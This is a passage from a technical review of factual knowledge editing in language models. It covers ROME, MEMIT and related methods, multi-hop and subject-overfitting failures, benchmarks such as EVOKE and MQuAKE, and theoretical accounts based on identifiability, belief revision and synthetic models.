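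They tested the prediction with PMET, a method closely related to MEMIT, on those six layers. When the edited fact came first in the chain, as in a question about the mayor of Spain's capital, the edited model answered 64.3 percent of the questions correctly. When it came second, as in the Picasso question, the model answered only 2.9 percent correctly. The unedited model scored 50.6 and 41.7 percent on the same two sets when graded against the original answers, so weak reasoning can't explain the difference.

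This doesn't quite prove that deeper layers hold a second copy of the fact. As with the *WALL-E* question, the edited key never occurs in the Picasso question, so the model might reach the old answer in some other way. Editing at different depths is a more direct test.

### The same edit at different depths

The January 2026 study edited GPT-J with ROME at layers 5, 10, 15 and 20, and tested it on two-hop questions from MQuAKE, the benchmark of chained facts. The edit changed the first fact in 240 questions and the second in 359. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. The study also tested "redundant editing", which copies the same fact into several layers. The specificity scores are from 100 CounterFact facts, under CounterFact's lenient rule.

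| Layers edited | Two-hop, first fact edited | Two-hop, second fact edited | Average | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 16.1 | 76.3 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 | 14.6 | 69.3 |
| 15 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 11.6 | 65.6 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 65.6 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9 | 12.5 | 20.2 | 50.8 |
| 5, 9, 13, 17, 20 | 22.5 | 25.3 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 31.6 | 17.0 |

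The single-layer results fit the order Biran and colleagues found. Edits to early layers work better when the changed fact comes first in the chain, and edits to late layers when it comes second. No single layer works well for both, and the person making the edit can't predict which kind of question users will ask.

Even at layer 20, only 10.0 percent of the second-fact questions succeeded. One reason is that late edits often fail when a question is reworded. Accuracy on reworded direct questions about the edited fact fell from 79.7 percent at layer 5 to 28.1 percent at layer 20 for second facts, and from 92.5 to 31.7 percent for first facts. To separate this problem from the order of the layers, the researchers divided two-hop accuracy by accuracy on reworded questions. For second facts, this ratio is about 0.05 at layer 5 and 0.36 at layer 20, so depth matters much more than the raw scores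 suggest.

Late edits may handle new wording badly because the subject's key depends more on the wording of the prompt in later layers. Across 500 MQuAKE edits, the cosine similarity between keys from the original and reworded prompts fell steadily with depth, from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. By the later layers, attention has had more opportunities to mix the preceding words into the key, so a reworded prompt generally receives less of the edit. Late edits also leave attention fewer layers to carry the new value to the end of the prompt, so key similarity may not be the only cause.

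### Would editing more layers solve the problem?

Copying the edit into six layers raised average two-hop accuracy from 16.1 to 31.6 percent. The whole gain came from questions in which the second fact had changed. When the first fact had changed, accuracy fell from 28.3 to 23.3 percent.

This pattern may come from a bias towards the new object rather than from better reasoning. If an edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, "Spain" is the right answer to the two-hop question about the country of the world's tallest building. A model that gives the new object too readily will get this right without chaining any facts. The specificity score of 17.0 percent suggests that this was happening, since the edited models usually preferred the new object for neighbouring subjects too. They also did worse on the first half of the question, such as which building is the tallest, where accuracy fell from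 74.9 to 50.1 percent. A measure of variety in their generated text dropped from 621 to 290, a sign of heavy repetition.

The experiment also changes both the number of edited layers and the total strength of the change. The researchers computed every ROME edit separately on the original model, each one strong enough to work alone, and then installed them all. Six edits together are therefore much stronger than one. MEMIT divides a single change between its layers, so its specificity doesn't collapse like this. Testing whether the number of layers matters in itself would require keeping the total strength constant.

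Edits to the first fact can fail because the model favours the new object so strongly that it blocks the final answer. Leftover copies of the old fact don't seem to be the main problem. After an edit at layer 5, the model often gave the edited object as its final answer, naming the Eiffel Tower when asked for a country. In a separate analysis, the researchers ignored this intermediate answer and took the model's next choice. The number of correct answers rose from 85 to 121, the same number that the unedited model got right without this adjustment, so the edited model could use the new fact.

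Zhang and colleagues' method, IFMET, takes a more targeted approach to deeper layers. It first makes an ordinary PMET edit in GPT-J's layers 3 to 8, then makes another in layers 16 to 20, at the last token of a two-hop prompt such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". They used a subset of MQuAKE to test which parts of the method were necessary.

| Version | Multi-hop accuracy | Specificity |
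|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edit in early layers only | 15.9 | 78.6 |
| Plus deeper layers, with the ordinary prompt | 17.7 | 77.7 |
| Plus early layers again, with a two-hop prompt | 15.1 | 70.3 |
| Plus deeper layers, with a two-hop prompt (IFMET) | 28.4 | 69.9 |

Editing deeper layers with the ordinary prompt added less than two points. The gain appeared only when the researchers edited deeper layers with a prompt that made the model infer the subject. Accuracy was also much lower, at 18.1 percent, without the second edit at the last token. So the number of layers matters less than whether the edit matches the layer, position and vector that the model uses to answer such a question.

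On the full set of 3,000 chains, without written reasoning, IFMET raised accuracy from 6.5 to 33.4 percent for questions whose edited facts came late in the chain. The share of these questions to which the model still gave the old answer fell from 41.9 to 24.3 percent. These results may somewhat overstate the improvement, because the two-hop prompts used the same relations as the benchmark and some may closely resemble its questions. IFMET also needs extra facts for each edit, such as cities located in Spain, so it partly solves the problem by training on examples of the consequences.

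Editing can fail even in a model with only one layer, where leftover copies of a fact in other layers can't be responsible. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) tested one-layer transformers on sentences about books and their authors. When the researchers changed 10 percent of the facts, replacing the whole MLP with a newly built one scored about twice as high as ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit on a combined measure of efficacy, specificity and paraphrase accuracy. But changing a tenth of the facts produces a lot of interference between edits, so this result is more relevant to mass editing than to why a single edit fails to generalise.

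### Attention layers and relation tokens

No matter how many MLP layers an edit covers, old information could still reach the answer through attention or through tokens other than the subject's last one.

Some information leaves the subject's name early. In about half of the LLaMA facts that Hochman and colleagues studied, and 64 percent of the Qwen facts, at least one necessary layer also had to pass information directly from the name to later tokens, so the finished vector at the name was not enough by itself. In about 15 percent of all the sets of layers they found, this transfer began at the first layer. An edit does not change information that leaves the name before the edited layer.

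Models can also recall facts at the words after the subject. Hochman and colleagues summarise earlier work in which models retrieved answers at the relation's tokens and at the last token of the prompt, using deeper attention and MLP layers that link the subject and relation to an answer. In "The Space Needle is located in the city of", some of the recall would then happen after "Needle", where ROME's key doesn't occur.

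MLP layers still seem to do more of this late work than attention does. Biran and colleagues looked at which part of a layer first made the final answer the top prediction at the last token. In LLaMA 2 13B, an MLP output did so for 68.5 percent of correctly answered two-hop questions and an attention output for 28.8 percent. In LLaMA 3 8B, the figures were only 17.6 and 9.7 percent, so the method misses most of what happens in that model.

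Holmov and colleagues give attention a larger role. After an edit, attention in later layers contributed far more to the new object than it had to the old one before, and their mask removed this excess. They call it overattention and argue that it is how edits succeed. But attention normally carries the answer from the subject to the end of the prompt, and ROME makes that answer much stronger. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability was 4.5 percent for the old object before editing and 87 percent for the new one afterwards. A stronger answer at the subject should increase attention's contribution even if attention works exactly as before. In their other experiment, keeping the mask in place during editing reduced ROME's success from 98 to 38 percent. This shows that ROME needs the masked weights, but not that attention is the reason.

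Direct attempts to edit relations have produced little so far. In *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT*, Li, Chen and Wang (2024) traced how a GPT model identifies the relation between two things in a sentence, and found effects in early MLP layers and in attention near the end of the prompt. They then compared edits at layer 5 with edits at layer 17, the layer ROME usually edits. Both edits succeeded on almost every original prompt, but neither carried over to new wording. Paraphrase success was 41.07 percent at layer 5 and 40.71 percent at layer 17, a difference of about two items out of 560, and the unedited model had already scored 39.29 percent. In their sample record, the subject of the edit is the word "relation" itself, which makes it doubtful that the experiment changed how the model stores any particular relation.

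## Tests of what an edit attaches to: the fact or the subject

After an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, a model may place the tower in Paris, or it may answer "Paris" to any question that mentions the Space Needle, which is called subject overfitting. In both cases it completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris", so neither efficacy tests nor paraphrases of the same question can distinguish the two. If subject overfitting is common, edits may fail on related questions because the model favours the new object over the right answer, and leftover traces of the old fact would be a less important cause.

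### A question about another property

When the edited model completes "The Space Needle was designed by", the layer returns the full new value, just as it does for the edited prompt, because words after the name don't affect the key. "Pike Place Market is located in the city of" has a different key and gets almost none of the change. The update formula therefore predicts errors on other questions about the tower, but few on questions about other landmarks.

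The formula doesn't predict how many errors there will be. If the new value encodes a location, later layers may still retrieve the architect correctly. If it only makes "Paris" more likely, the model may name Paris as the architect. Either kind of value can satisfy ROME's search.

*Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL that made Chinese the native language of the footballer Lionel Messi also changed the model's answer for his club from FC Barcelona to Shanghai Shenhua. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a cruder error, in which a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in New York gave the tower's colour as "New York". The tests below compare the right answer with the edited object, so they catch the second kind of error but can miss the first, because "Shanghai Shenhua"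 is not "Chinese".

### The EVOKE benchmark

*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduces the EVOKE benchmark, which measures how often the edited object appears where it doesn't belong. EVOKE has 1,489 false edits, taken from CounterFact and the popular subset of RippleEdits. One changes the origin of Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia.

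| Task | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Spike Hughes originates from … | Philadelphia |
| Paraphrase | Spike Hughes is native to … | Philadelphia |
| Subject specificity | The profession of Spike Hughes is … | musician |
| Relation specificity | Max Mosley originates from … | London |
| Multi-hop reasoning | Which food is Spike Hughes's home city famous for? | cheesesteaks |
| Prefix distraction | The new fact, followed by the question about Max Mosley | London |

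In the last four tasks the edited object is never correct, so the simplest measure of error is its average probability. When GPT-J was asked about another property of the edited subject, this probability rose from 0.6 percent before editing to 54.2 percent after ROME edits and 33.5 percent after MEMIT edits. The average probability of the right answer fell from 7.0 percent to 1.8 percent after ROME edits and 2.9 percent after MEMIT edits.

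Two other measures allow a comparison between subject overfitting and the leftover-fact explanation. The Editing Overfit Score is the percentage of questions on which the right answer is more probable than the edited object, so a higher score is better, despite the name. The Answer Modify Score is the percentage on which the right answer is more probable than the old one. Subtracting each score from 100 shows how often the corresponding wrong answer was more probable than the right one on multi-hop questions.

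| Model | Method | Edited object beats right answer | Old answer beats right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 53.9 | 24.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 42.9 | 27.4 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 65.1 | 19.1 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 49.5 | 24.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | ROME | 36.0 | 22.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 51.8 | 18.3 |

In every row, the edited object was the more frequent obstacle. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* found a similar pattern in GPT-J, where the edited model favoured the intermediate answer over the final one in up to 55.8 percent of two-hop cases, compared with 3.2 percent before editing. The new fact still had some effect. After ROME edits in GPT-J, the average probability of the right multi-hop answer rose from 5.2 to 18.0 percent, but that of the edited object rose further, to 41.0 percent.

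These questions all name the edited subject. When the edited fact is the second step in a chain of reasoning, as in the Picasso question, the old answer is the more likely error. Subject overfitting and surviving old information may therefore explain failures on different kinds of question.

### Results from newer models

In October 2026, Ye and colleagues ran EVOKE on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-v0.3-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. The methods they tested included fine-tuning and MEND, the trained network that predicts weight changes. The table shows how often the edited object was more probable than the right answer. "Same subject" means a question about another property of the edited subject, and "same relation" means the edited question asked about a different subject.

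| Method | Llama, same subject | Llama, same relation | Mistral, same subject | Mistral, same relation | Qwen, same subject | Qwen, same relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.2 | 10.4 | 2.4 | 16.2 | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| ROME | 57.4 | 15.5 | 50.9 | 19.4 | 67.3 | 18.4 |
| MEMIT | 72.9 | 18.3 | 70.3 | 21.2 | 75.3 | 18.6 |
| MEND | 26.0 | 60.1 | 24.0 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 84.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 88.2 | 92.2 | 99.8 | 98.4 | 91.7 | 93.1 |

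MEMIT's same-relation error rates are 18 to 21 percent, only 5 to 8 points above those of the unedited models. Nearly all the damage is to the edited subject, as the formula predicts. Fine-tuning overfits to both subject and relation, and MEND mostly to the relation. Neither method uses the key at the subject's last token, so ROME and MEMIT probably overfit mainly to the subject because they use that key, not because editing tends to overfit in general.

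The two kinds of question cover different edits. The 458 same-subject questions come from RippleEdits and concern popular subjects, while the same-relation questions come from CounterFact. But popularity can't be the main reason for the gap, because Liu and colleagues added same-subject questions to CounterFact and found similar results. After ROME edits, the edited object ranked above the right answer in 58.9 percent of cases in GPT-2 XL, 51.5 percent in GPT-J and 46.4 percent in Llama-2-7B.

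On multi-hop questions, the models ranked the edited object above the right answer in 30 to 41 percent of cases after ROME edits and 29 to 45 percent after MEMIT edits. That is a large share, but many multi-hop failures have other causes. All these rates come from comparing the probabilities of two answers, and the same edited models do considerably better when they write whole answers in chat.

### Moving the edit to the relation

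If the subject's key causes the problem, an edit at another token should produce different errors. Liu and colleagues tested this by editing at the last token of the relation, which is also the last token of the prompt. By then the model has processed both the subject and the question. They edited layer 36 in GPT-2 XL and layer 18 in GPT-J, which are later than the layers ROME edits. Their full method, RETS, adds a constraint that protects the outputs for other subjects with the same relation. The table gives the percentage of questions passed under CounterFact's lenient rule.

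| Model | Position of the edit | Paraphrases | Same subject, other relation | Same relation, other subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Subject (ROME) | 96.4 | 41.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | Relation, no constraint | 67.2 | 86.9 | 35.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Relation, with constraint (RETS) | 71.5 | 78.5 | 68.6 |
| GPT-J | Subject (ROME) | 99.0 | 48.5 | 79.4 |
| GPT-J | Relation, no constraint | 82.0 | 90.7 | 23.7 |
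| GPT-J | Relation, with constraint (RETS) | 74.2 | 83.3 | 65.5 |

Moving the edit reversed the pattern. Other facts about the subject mostly survived, but without the constraint the new object spread to other subjects. The constraint prevented most of this spread. Performance on paraphrases fell in both versions, probably because the key at the end of the prompt depends on the wording of the whole question.

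ROME and MEMIT also succeed partly because they edit at the subject's last token. *Everything is Editable* (2024) reports that when ROME used the last token of the question instead, its accuracy fell from 77.9 to 44.1 percent on original questions and from 68.4 to 23.6 percent on paraphrases. MEMIT's accuracy fell from 74.8 to 37.6 percent on original questions and from 64.3 to 27.1 percent on paraphrases. RETS kept its efficacy at 100 percent in both GPT models, so editing at the question's last token can work, though perhaps only in a suitable layer.

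Wang and colleagues studied why an edited object also appears in answers about the subject's other properties. In GPT-J, the more a ROME edit increased attention from the end of the prompt to the subject's last token, the more probable the edited object became on these questions (a correlation of 0.53, using the attention head with the largest increase in each layer). They then replaced the edited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers with the unedited model's weights on the same prompts. This cut the edited object's probability by 54.0 percent on one kind of test and 89.6 percent on the other, which shows, as the correlation alone could not, that attention is part of the cause.

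### Several edits to one subject

A shared key also causes problems when someone edits two facts about the same person. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the basketball player LeBron James. One edit changes his team from the Lakers to the Warriors, and another changes his citizenship from the United States to England. Afterwards the model gives his citizenship as England, as intended, but names Phoenix as his team.

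CounterFact rarely has several facts about the same subject, with an average of 1.1 records per subject. Duan and colleagues therefore built S2RKE, which has 22,064 records about 4,503 subjects, or 4.9 per subject. They made sequences of edits in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-2-7B, repeating each test 30 times with different facts. With ROME, MEMIT and the related method PMET, the first edit scored much lower when the last edit was about the same subject than when it was about a different one. Methods that don't write under the subject's key showed little difference, although some of them edited so poorly that their scores could not have dropped much.

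Duan and colleagues attribute the interference to the keys, whose cosine similarity is close to 1 for two facts about one subject. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Both ROME and MEMIT start their search from the vector already in the model and add a change to it, so the second edit begins with the first in place. The two could coexist if each change affected only its own relation. The second edit probably damages the first because its change also affects answers to questions about other relations, which is another case of subject overfitting.

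Large batches show the same conflict. *MEMIT-Merge* reports that, with 100 false facts about "John Smith", MEMIT's efficacy was 27 percent in GPT-J, 31 percent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 38 percent in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With 100 different subjects, efficacy was 99 or 100 percent. The merged method searches for a single value that satisfies all the facts about a subject, and it raised the three scores to 51, 67 and 71 percent. One vector can evidently give different answers to dozens of questions about the same person if the search optimises it for all of them at once.

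But such a vector may be fragile. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, added random noise to edited values in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured how much noise each could take before the answers failed. The average limit was a noise length of 92.9 for values that held a single fact, but only 23.3 for merged values. Rewriting a prompt as an instruction shifted the edited output by about 26.1 on average, slightly above the limit for merged values. They conclude that this excess determines the failure, but the averages are close, and a shift in one direction may do more or less harm than random noise of the same length.

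### Learning rate and clamp

Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce overfitting with a method called Learn the Inference (LTI), which uses in-context editing as a model for the weight edit. The unedited model first processes a sentence such as "Imagine that Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs", followed by the prompt. The search for a value then has three aims:

1. Match the vector that this run produces at the subject's last token in a later layer.
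2. Match its predictions at the end of the prompt.
3. Make the new object probable, as in an ordinary edit.

LTI repaired some of the damage that edits did to GPT-J's answers to same-subject questions, but most of it remained. The unedited model ranked the right answer above the edited object on 80.4 percent of these questions. LTI raised the share from 17.7 to 29.9 percent for MEMIT and from 6.8 to 28.4 percent for ROME. It also lowered paraphrase scores by 3 to 4 points.

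Ye and colleagues suspected a more ordinary cause, the learning rate of 0.5 that LTI and most other descendants of ROME and MEMIT inherited for the value search. Such large steps can produce very long vectors, which MEMIT then clamps, or shortens to its length limit. For Llama-3.1-8B, they followed a common setting that lets the change be up to four times as long as the original vector, a much looser limit than MEMIT's original one for GPT-J. Across 1,031 edits, the clamped vectors were still far outside the normal range for subjects in that model. With a learning rate of 0.01, the vectors fell within that range.

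MEMIT with the lower learning rate then beat MEMIT-LTI on efficacy and on all four overfitting tasks. This weakens the case for LTI's three constraints, but the comparison has gaps. Ye and colleagues changed two settings, because they also raised the maximum number of steps from 25 to 100. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, a rough measure of how far the search can move, fell from 12.5 to 1. The improved version may therefore work mainly because its edits are smaller. Smaller edits might also fail on more paraphrases, which the comparison didn't include, and efficacy under the lenient rule doesn't reliably reveal such failures. They tested only one model and didn't try LTI at the lower rate.

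An earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues gives some reason for this concern. They varied ROME's learning rate, number of steps and essence-drift penalty in GPT-J, and measured success by the new object's average probability on original prompts and paraphrases. Settings that made edits more successful also made them less specific. A penalty on excess attention to the subject gave a better trade-off than any of these settings, but it raised the same-subject score only from 11.9 to 27.8 percent, compared with 79.7 percent in the unedited model.

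### Tuning or design?

The design, rather than the learning rate, explains which questions go wrong. Fine-tuning and MEND also have learning rates, but their errors aren't concentrated on questions about the edited subject, and moving the edit to the relation reverses the pattern. Lowering the learning rate affects only the value, so it can't change what fraction of an edit carries over to another question.

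How badly the model does on those questions depends more on the search for the value. The John Smith experiment shows that a value under a shared key can still distinguish between relations. Zhang and colleagues found further evidence when they added prompts to MEMIT's search. Adding paraphrases of the edited fact worsened all four overfitting scores, while adding true facts about the same subject, such as the location of Microsoft's headquarters, improved them all. Some of that gain came from the added facts having the same form as the same-subject test questions. But the result fits the idea that a search with only one relation does nothing to preserve the others.

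None of these experiments can show how much of the failure comes from tuning and how much from design. A better test would try both learning rates at both token positions, keep the number of steps fixed, and report results on paraphrases alongside those on the overfitting tasks, so that a weaker edit isn't mistaken for a more precise one.

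## Theory and small synthetic models

MEMIT can insert the same fact equally well with a high or a low learning rate, yet the resulting models can give different answers to other questions about the subject. Ye and colleagues treat this as a case of non-identifiability, the general problem that several models can fit the same data equally well. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues had already applied the idea to ordinary language model training in *Position* (2024).

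### The identifiability argument

For edits, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An edit request fixes the model's behaviour only on the prompts it contains.
2. Many settings of the weights fit those prompts equally well.
3. These settings can give different answers to questions outside the request.
4. So something other than the request must select among them.

Ye and colleagues describe an edit in terms of the KL divergence between the model and a target distribution that contains only the edited sentence, such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of Paris". A question about the tower's country has probability zero in that distribution, so the divergence can be zero however the model answers it.

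Many different weight matrices satisfy ROME's editing constraint. Even after ROME has chosen a value v*, the constraint Ŵk* = v* gives only 1,600 equations for the 10,240,000 weights of one GPT-2 XL matrix. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 2), the constraint fixes the first column of the matrix at (0, 2) but allows any second column. The value isn't unique either, since many vectors make "Paris" likely after one prompt.

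Now take two hypothetical edited models that both give "Paris" a probability of 99 percent on the edited prompt.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The Space Needle is located in the city of … | Paris | Paris |
| The country of the city where the Space Needle stands is … | France | the United States |

If a procedure uses only the loss on the first prompt, nothing in that loss favours model A. A third model might answer "Paris" to both prompts, which would be subject overfitting. Which model results depends on other influences, called inductive biases, such as the weights before the edit, the layer, the update formula and the learning rate.

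### How much does the argument prove?

The argument is sound, but it shows only that fitting the request doesn't guarantee generalisation, not that generalisation is unlikely.

Reizinger and colleagues demonstrated the difference with small transformers trained on strings such as "aaabbb", where a run of a's is followed by the same number of b's. A prompt such as "abaa" can't occur in this language, so the training loss doesn't depend on how a model continues it. Models with ordinary training still equalised the two counts when continuing such prompts 43.7 percent of the time on average, while untrained models never did. The researchers then trained some models further on impossible prompts. Models trained on bad continuations never equalised the counts, while those trained on good ones did so 83 percent of the time. All three kinds of trained model had almost the same validation loss, between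 0.020 and 0.022.

Real text rules out very few prompts completely, so the strict version of the argument rarely applies to it. Reizinger and colleagues therefore prove a weaker version in a simplified setting. For a model that can learn a task from examples in its prompt, there is another model that can't, and the KL divergence between the two can be arbitrarily small. Yet real language models do learn from examples in their prompts, so something in ordinary training evidently tends to select useful solutions. Non-identifiability by itself therefore can't explain why edits generalise worse than training does. One difference is that training constrains the model on an enormous number of prompts, while an edit constrains it on only one or a few.

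The identifiability argument also fails to explain why edits succeed so unevenly. It applies equally to paraphrases, two-hop questions and reversed questions, because the edit request contains none of them. But in Ma and colleagues' tests, ROME succeeded on most paraphrases and almost no reversed questions. The overlap between keys predicts this difference.

Ye and colleagues list three ways to get a better selection. The first is to add the consequences to the request, as ChainEdit does, which takes more data and computation. The second is to use knowledge of the model's internals to restrict the change, as ROME and MEMIT do. The third is to train a network to produce the edits, as MEND does, though Ye and colleagues doubt that anyone has enough well-edited models to train it on.

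They also give a reason why an edit might generalise without any of this. If each relation is treated as a function, the edit sets city(Space Needle) = Paris, and the model already has country(Paris) = France. If the model answers the two-hop question "Which country is the Space Needle in?" by working out country(city(Space Needle)), it must answer France, even though the edit request never included that question. The edit has to change only one function, because the model learned the other, and how to combine them, in training. This depends on the model combining the two functions rather than recalling the tower's country as a separate fact.

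### Belief revision as a standard for edits

To say that an editing method selected the wrong model, we need a standard for the right one. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase and colleagues take this standard from the philosophy of belief revision, which studies how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new.

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the classical theory of belief revision, known as AGM, in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes all its logical consequences. As *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) explains, revising the set means adding a new belief while keeping the whole consistent, and if a belief has to be removed, as little else as possible should be removed with it. An agent that comes to believe the Space Needle is in Paris, and still believes that Paris is in France, therefore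 also believes the Space Needle is in France without any further step.

ROME also minimises change, but it measures change by the matrix's outputs for old keys and has no term for consistency. After an edit that moves the Space Needle to another city, a list of Seattle's landmarks should no longer include it, but ROME's formula penalises any change to the output for "Seattle".

Hase and colleagues doubt that current models have a process for revising beliefs that an edit could use. Training on fixed text rewards predicting the next token and never requires a model to give up an old belief in light of new evidence. A few more steps of the same training on one sentence about Paris may therefore have little to do with revising a belief. They mention some contrary evidence that models sometimes learn more during fine-tuning from sources that have proved informative. They also suggest that a language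 model may imitate many authors and have no single set of beliefs. In that case, an edit might fail in a new context because that context leads the model to imitate a different author.

### An edited model against an exact Bayesian answer

AGM treats belief as all or nothing, so Hase and colleagues used Bayesian probabilities, which allow degrees of belief, in their experiment. They built an artificial world from Wikidata in which some properties depend on others. For example, where a person studied affects their likely occupation, and place of birth affects citizenship. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences from 100,000 facts, with some false sentences mixed in, and trained a transformer with 83 million parameters on them from scratch. The model memorised more than 90 percent of the facts.

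Because they had made the training data themselves, they could fit a Bayesian model to the same sentences and compute what it would believe after each edit. For a person's occupation, the calculation is

P(occupation) = sum over universities of P(occupation | university) × P(university)

In the Bayesian model, an edit is new evidence just strong enough to give the new fact a probability of at least 95 percent. Suppose 60 percent of one university's graduates are politicians, against 10 percent at another. If an edit raises the probability that someone attended the first to 95 percent, leaving 5 percent for the second, the probability that this person is a politician becomes 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 57.5 percent.

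Hase and colleagues used gradient descent, rather than ROME itself, to make rank-one changes to the same kind of matrix that ROME edits. They describe the method as extremely similar to ROME, but it doesn't compute a key for the subject or use the statistics in C. The table covers the edits that changed the Bayesian model's answer to a dependent question, and shows how often the language model's answer agreed with the Bayesian one.

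| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90 | 100 |
| A property of the same subject that depends on it | 97 | 1 |
| The edited relation, another subject | 91 | 90 |
| The dependent relation, another subject | 98 | 98 |

In one case, the edit changed Grace Stone Coates's university. This should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the language model didn't make this change. Across all such cases, the average gap between the model's probability for the dependent property and the Bayesian probability grew from 0.34 to 0.59.

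The 1 percent figure depends on a debatable choice of standard. The training text states each person's occupation directly in ten sentences, at least six of which agree. The Bayesian model uses these sentences to learn which occupations graduates of each university tend to have, and then infers the person's occupation from the university alone. That is correct for this artificial world, where education determines the distribution of occupations. In the real world, a reader who had seen six sentences calling Coates a producer could reasonably go on believing them after learning that she had studied somewhere else. A Bayesian model that also counted direct evidence about each person would probably change its answer less often. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that other Bayesian models are possible, but they don't discuss this point.

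Hase and colleagues also tested logical consistency, such as whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. The average error on negation was 0.22 before the edits and 0.23 after, so the model was already incoherent before editing. But the gap between the probability of a fact and the probability the model gave to "true" when asked about that fact rose from 0.40 to 0.52 over all edits. The edits made the new university likely as a completion without raising the probability of "true" to match. They note that a larger model with some logical ability might do better.

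A Bayesian standard also covers how firmly a model should hold a new fact. After one head in two tosses of a coin, or twenty in forty, an observer with no prior preference gives heads a probability of 50 percent. One more head raises this to 60 percent after two tosses, but only to 51 percent after forty. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used such coins to test nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Depending on the model, a written record of 64 tosses carried the same weight as 20 to 53 new tosses, and a summary of the same counts carried the weight of 9 to 151. When they set a belief by adding a vector to the internal state of two 8-billion-parameter models, sixteen new tosses undid it, but a neutral passage of the same length did not. They didn't edit any weights, but the same test would suit edited models, because efficacy scores don't show how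 well a new fact holds up against contrary text.

### Representation Shattering

Hase and colleagues' model failed to update knowledge that should have changed after an edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses another artificial world to study the damage editing does to knowledge it should leave intact.

The synthetic world has 2,048 entities and three rings, each containing all the entities in its own random order. Eight relations per ring link an entity to its neighbours one to four steps away in either direction, so there are 24 relations and 49,152 basic facts. The model is a two-layer transformer trained on random walks through this graph.

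The researchers knew all the training data, so they could separate memory from inference. If the model has seen that B is one step clockwise from A, it can infer that A is one step anticlockwise from B, and they left many such reversed facts out of training. The unedited model got 94 to 99 percent of these right, depending on the ring, and 79 to 94 percent of held-out questions that combined two relations. Ordinary language models do much worse on reversed facts, but this one had seen both directions of every relation with many other entities.

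Nishi and colleagues found that the model's internal vectors for the entities formed a ring, in the same order as in the data. They took the output of the second attention layer for every entity and projected it into three dimensions with Isomap, a method that tries to preserve distances measured along a curved surface. The ring was visible at the relation token but not at the entity token, probably because the relevant ring depends on the relation, which the model has not yet processed at the entity token.

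To measure how far an edit distorts this shape, they compared the distances between all pairs of entities before and after:

R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖

Each D is a table of pairwise distances, and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. R is 0 if every distance stays the same and 0.1 if every distance grows by a tenth.

They then made false edits with ROME and other methods. An edit's distance is the number of steps along the ring from the old object to the new one. The table shows the average effect of single edits on facts from a ring that the edit didn't involve. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points, and the values of R appear to be percentages.

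| Distance | ROME, accuracy | ROME, R | MEMIT, accuracy | MEMIT, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.8 | 1.8 | −1.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | −67.0 | 21.9 | −51.9 | 7.5 |
| 3 | −76.1 | 26.5 | −64.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | −77.9 | 28.7 | −70.3 | 7.7 |

Nishi and colleagues call this distortion representation shattering and propose that it explains why editing harms a model's wider abilities. Among edits that corrected the model's own mistakes, distortion accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in lost accuracy (r² = 0.905). They regard the effect of distance as strong evidence that distortion causes the loss, but don't claim proof.

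Damage grows with distance, as they conclude, but most of the growth comes between distances 1 and 2. Beyond that, MEMIT's distortion hardly changes, and it falls slightly at distance 4 while accuracy keeps dropping. Distortion also doesn't predict damage well across methods, since MEMIT at distance 4 caused slightly more damage than ROME at distance 2 with about a third of the distortion.

Both measurements may have a simpler cause. Neighbours on the ring have similar vectors, so a small change can turn one answer into the next. In this experiment the search for a value could also stop as soon as the model's prediction switched to the new object, which would usually take fewer steps for a near neighbour. A more distant object needs a larger residual, and ROME's formula adds a fraction of that residual to the output for every overlapping key. The distortion would then be a result of ordinary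 interference. Varying the distance while keeping the size of the residual fixed would test this.

The damage also occurs when the new fact does not contradict the others. Corrective edits made the model's facts agree better with the graph, but they still lowered accuracy by about 22 points with ROME and by 7 to 10 points with MEMIT.

### How far the small model resembles a large one

In the QAEdit tests, single ROME edits to much larger models did far less harm to unrelated facts. The synthetic model's small size probably explains much of the difference. Its residual stream has only 24 dimensions for 2,048 entities. If its MLP has the usual fourfold width, a key has 96 entries, and by the earlier formula a typical token would receive about a tenth of an edit's intended change, compared with one eightieth in GPT-2 XL.

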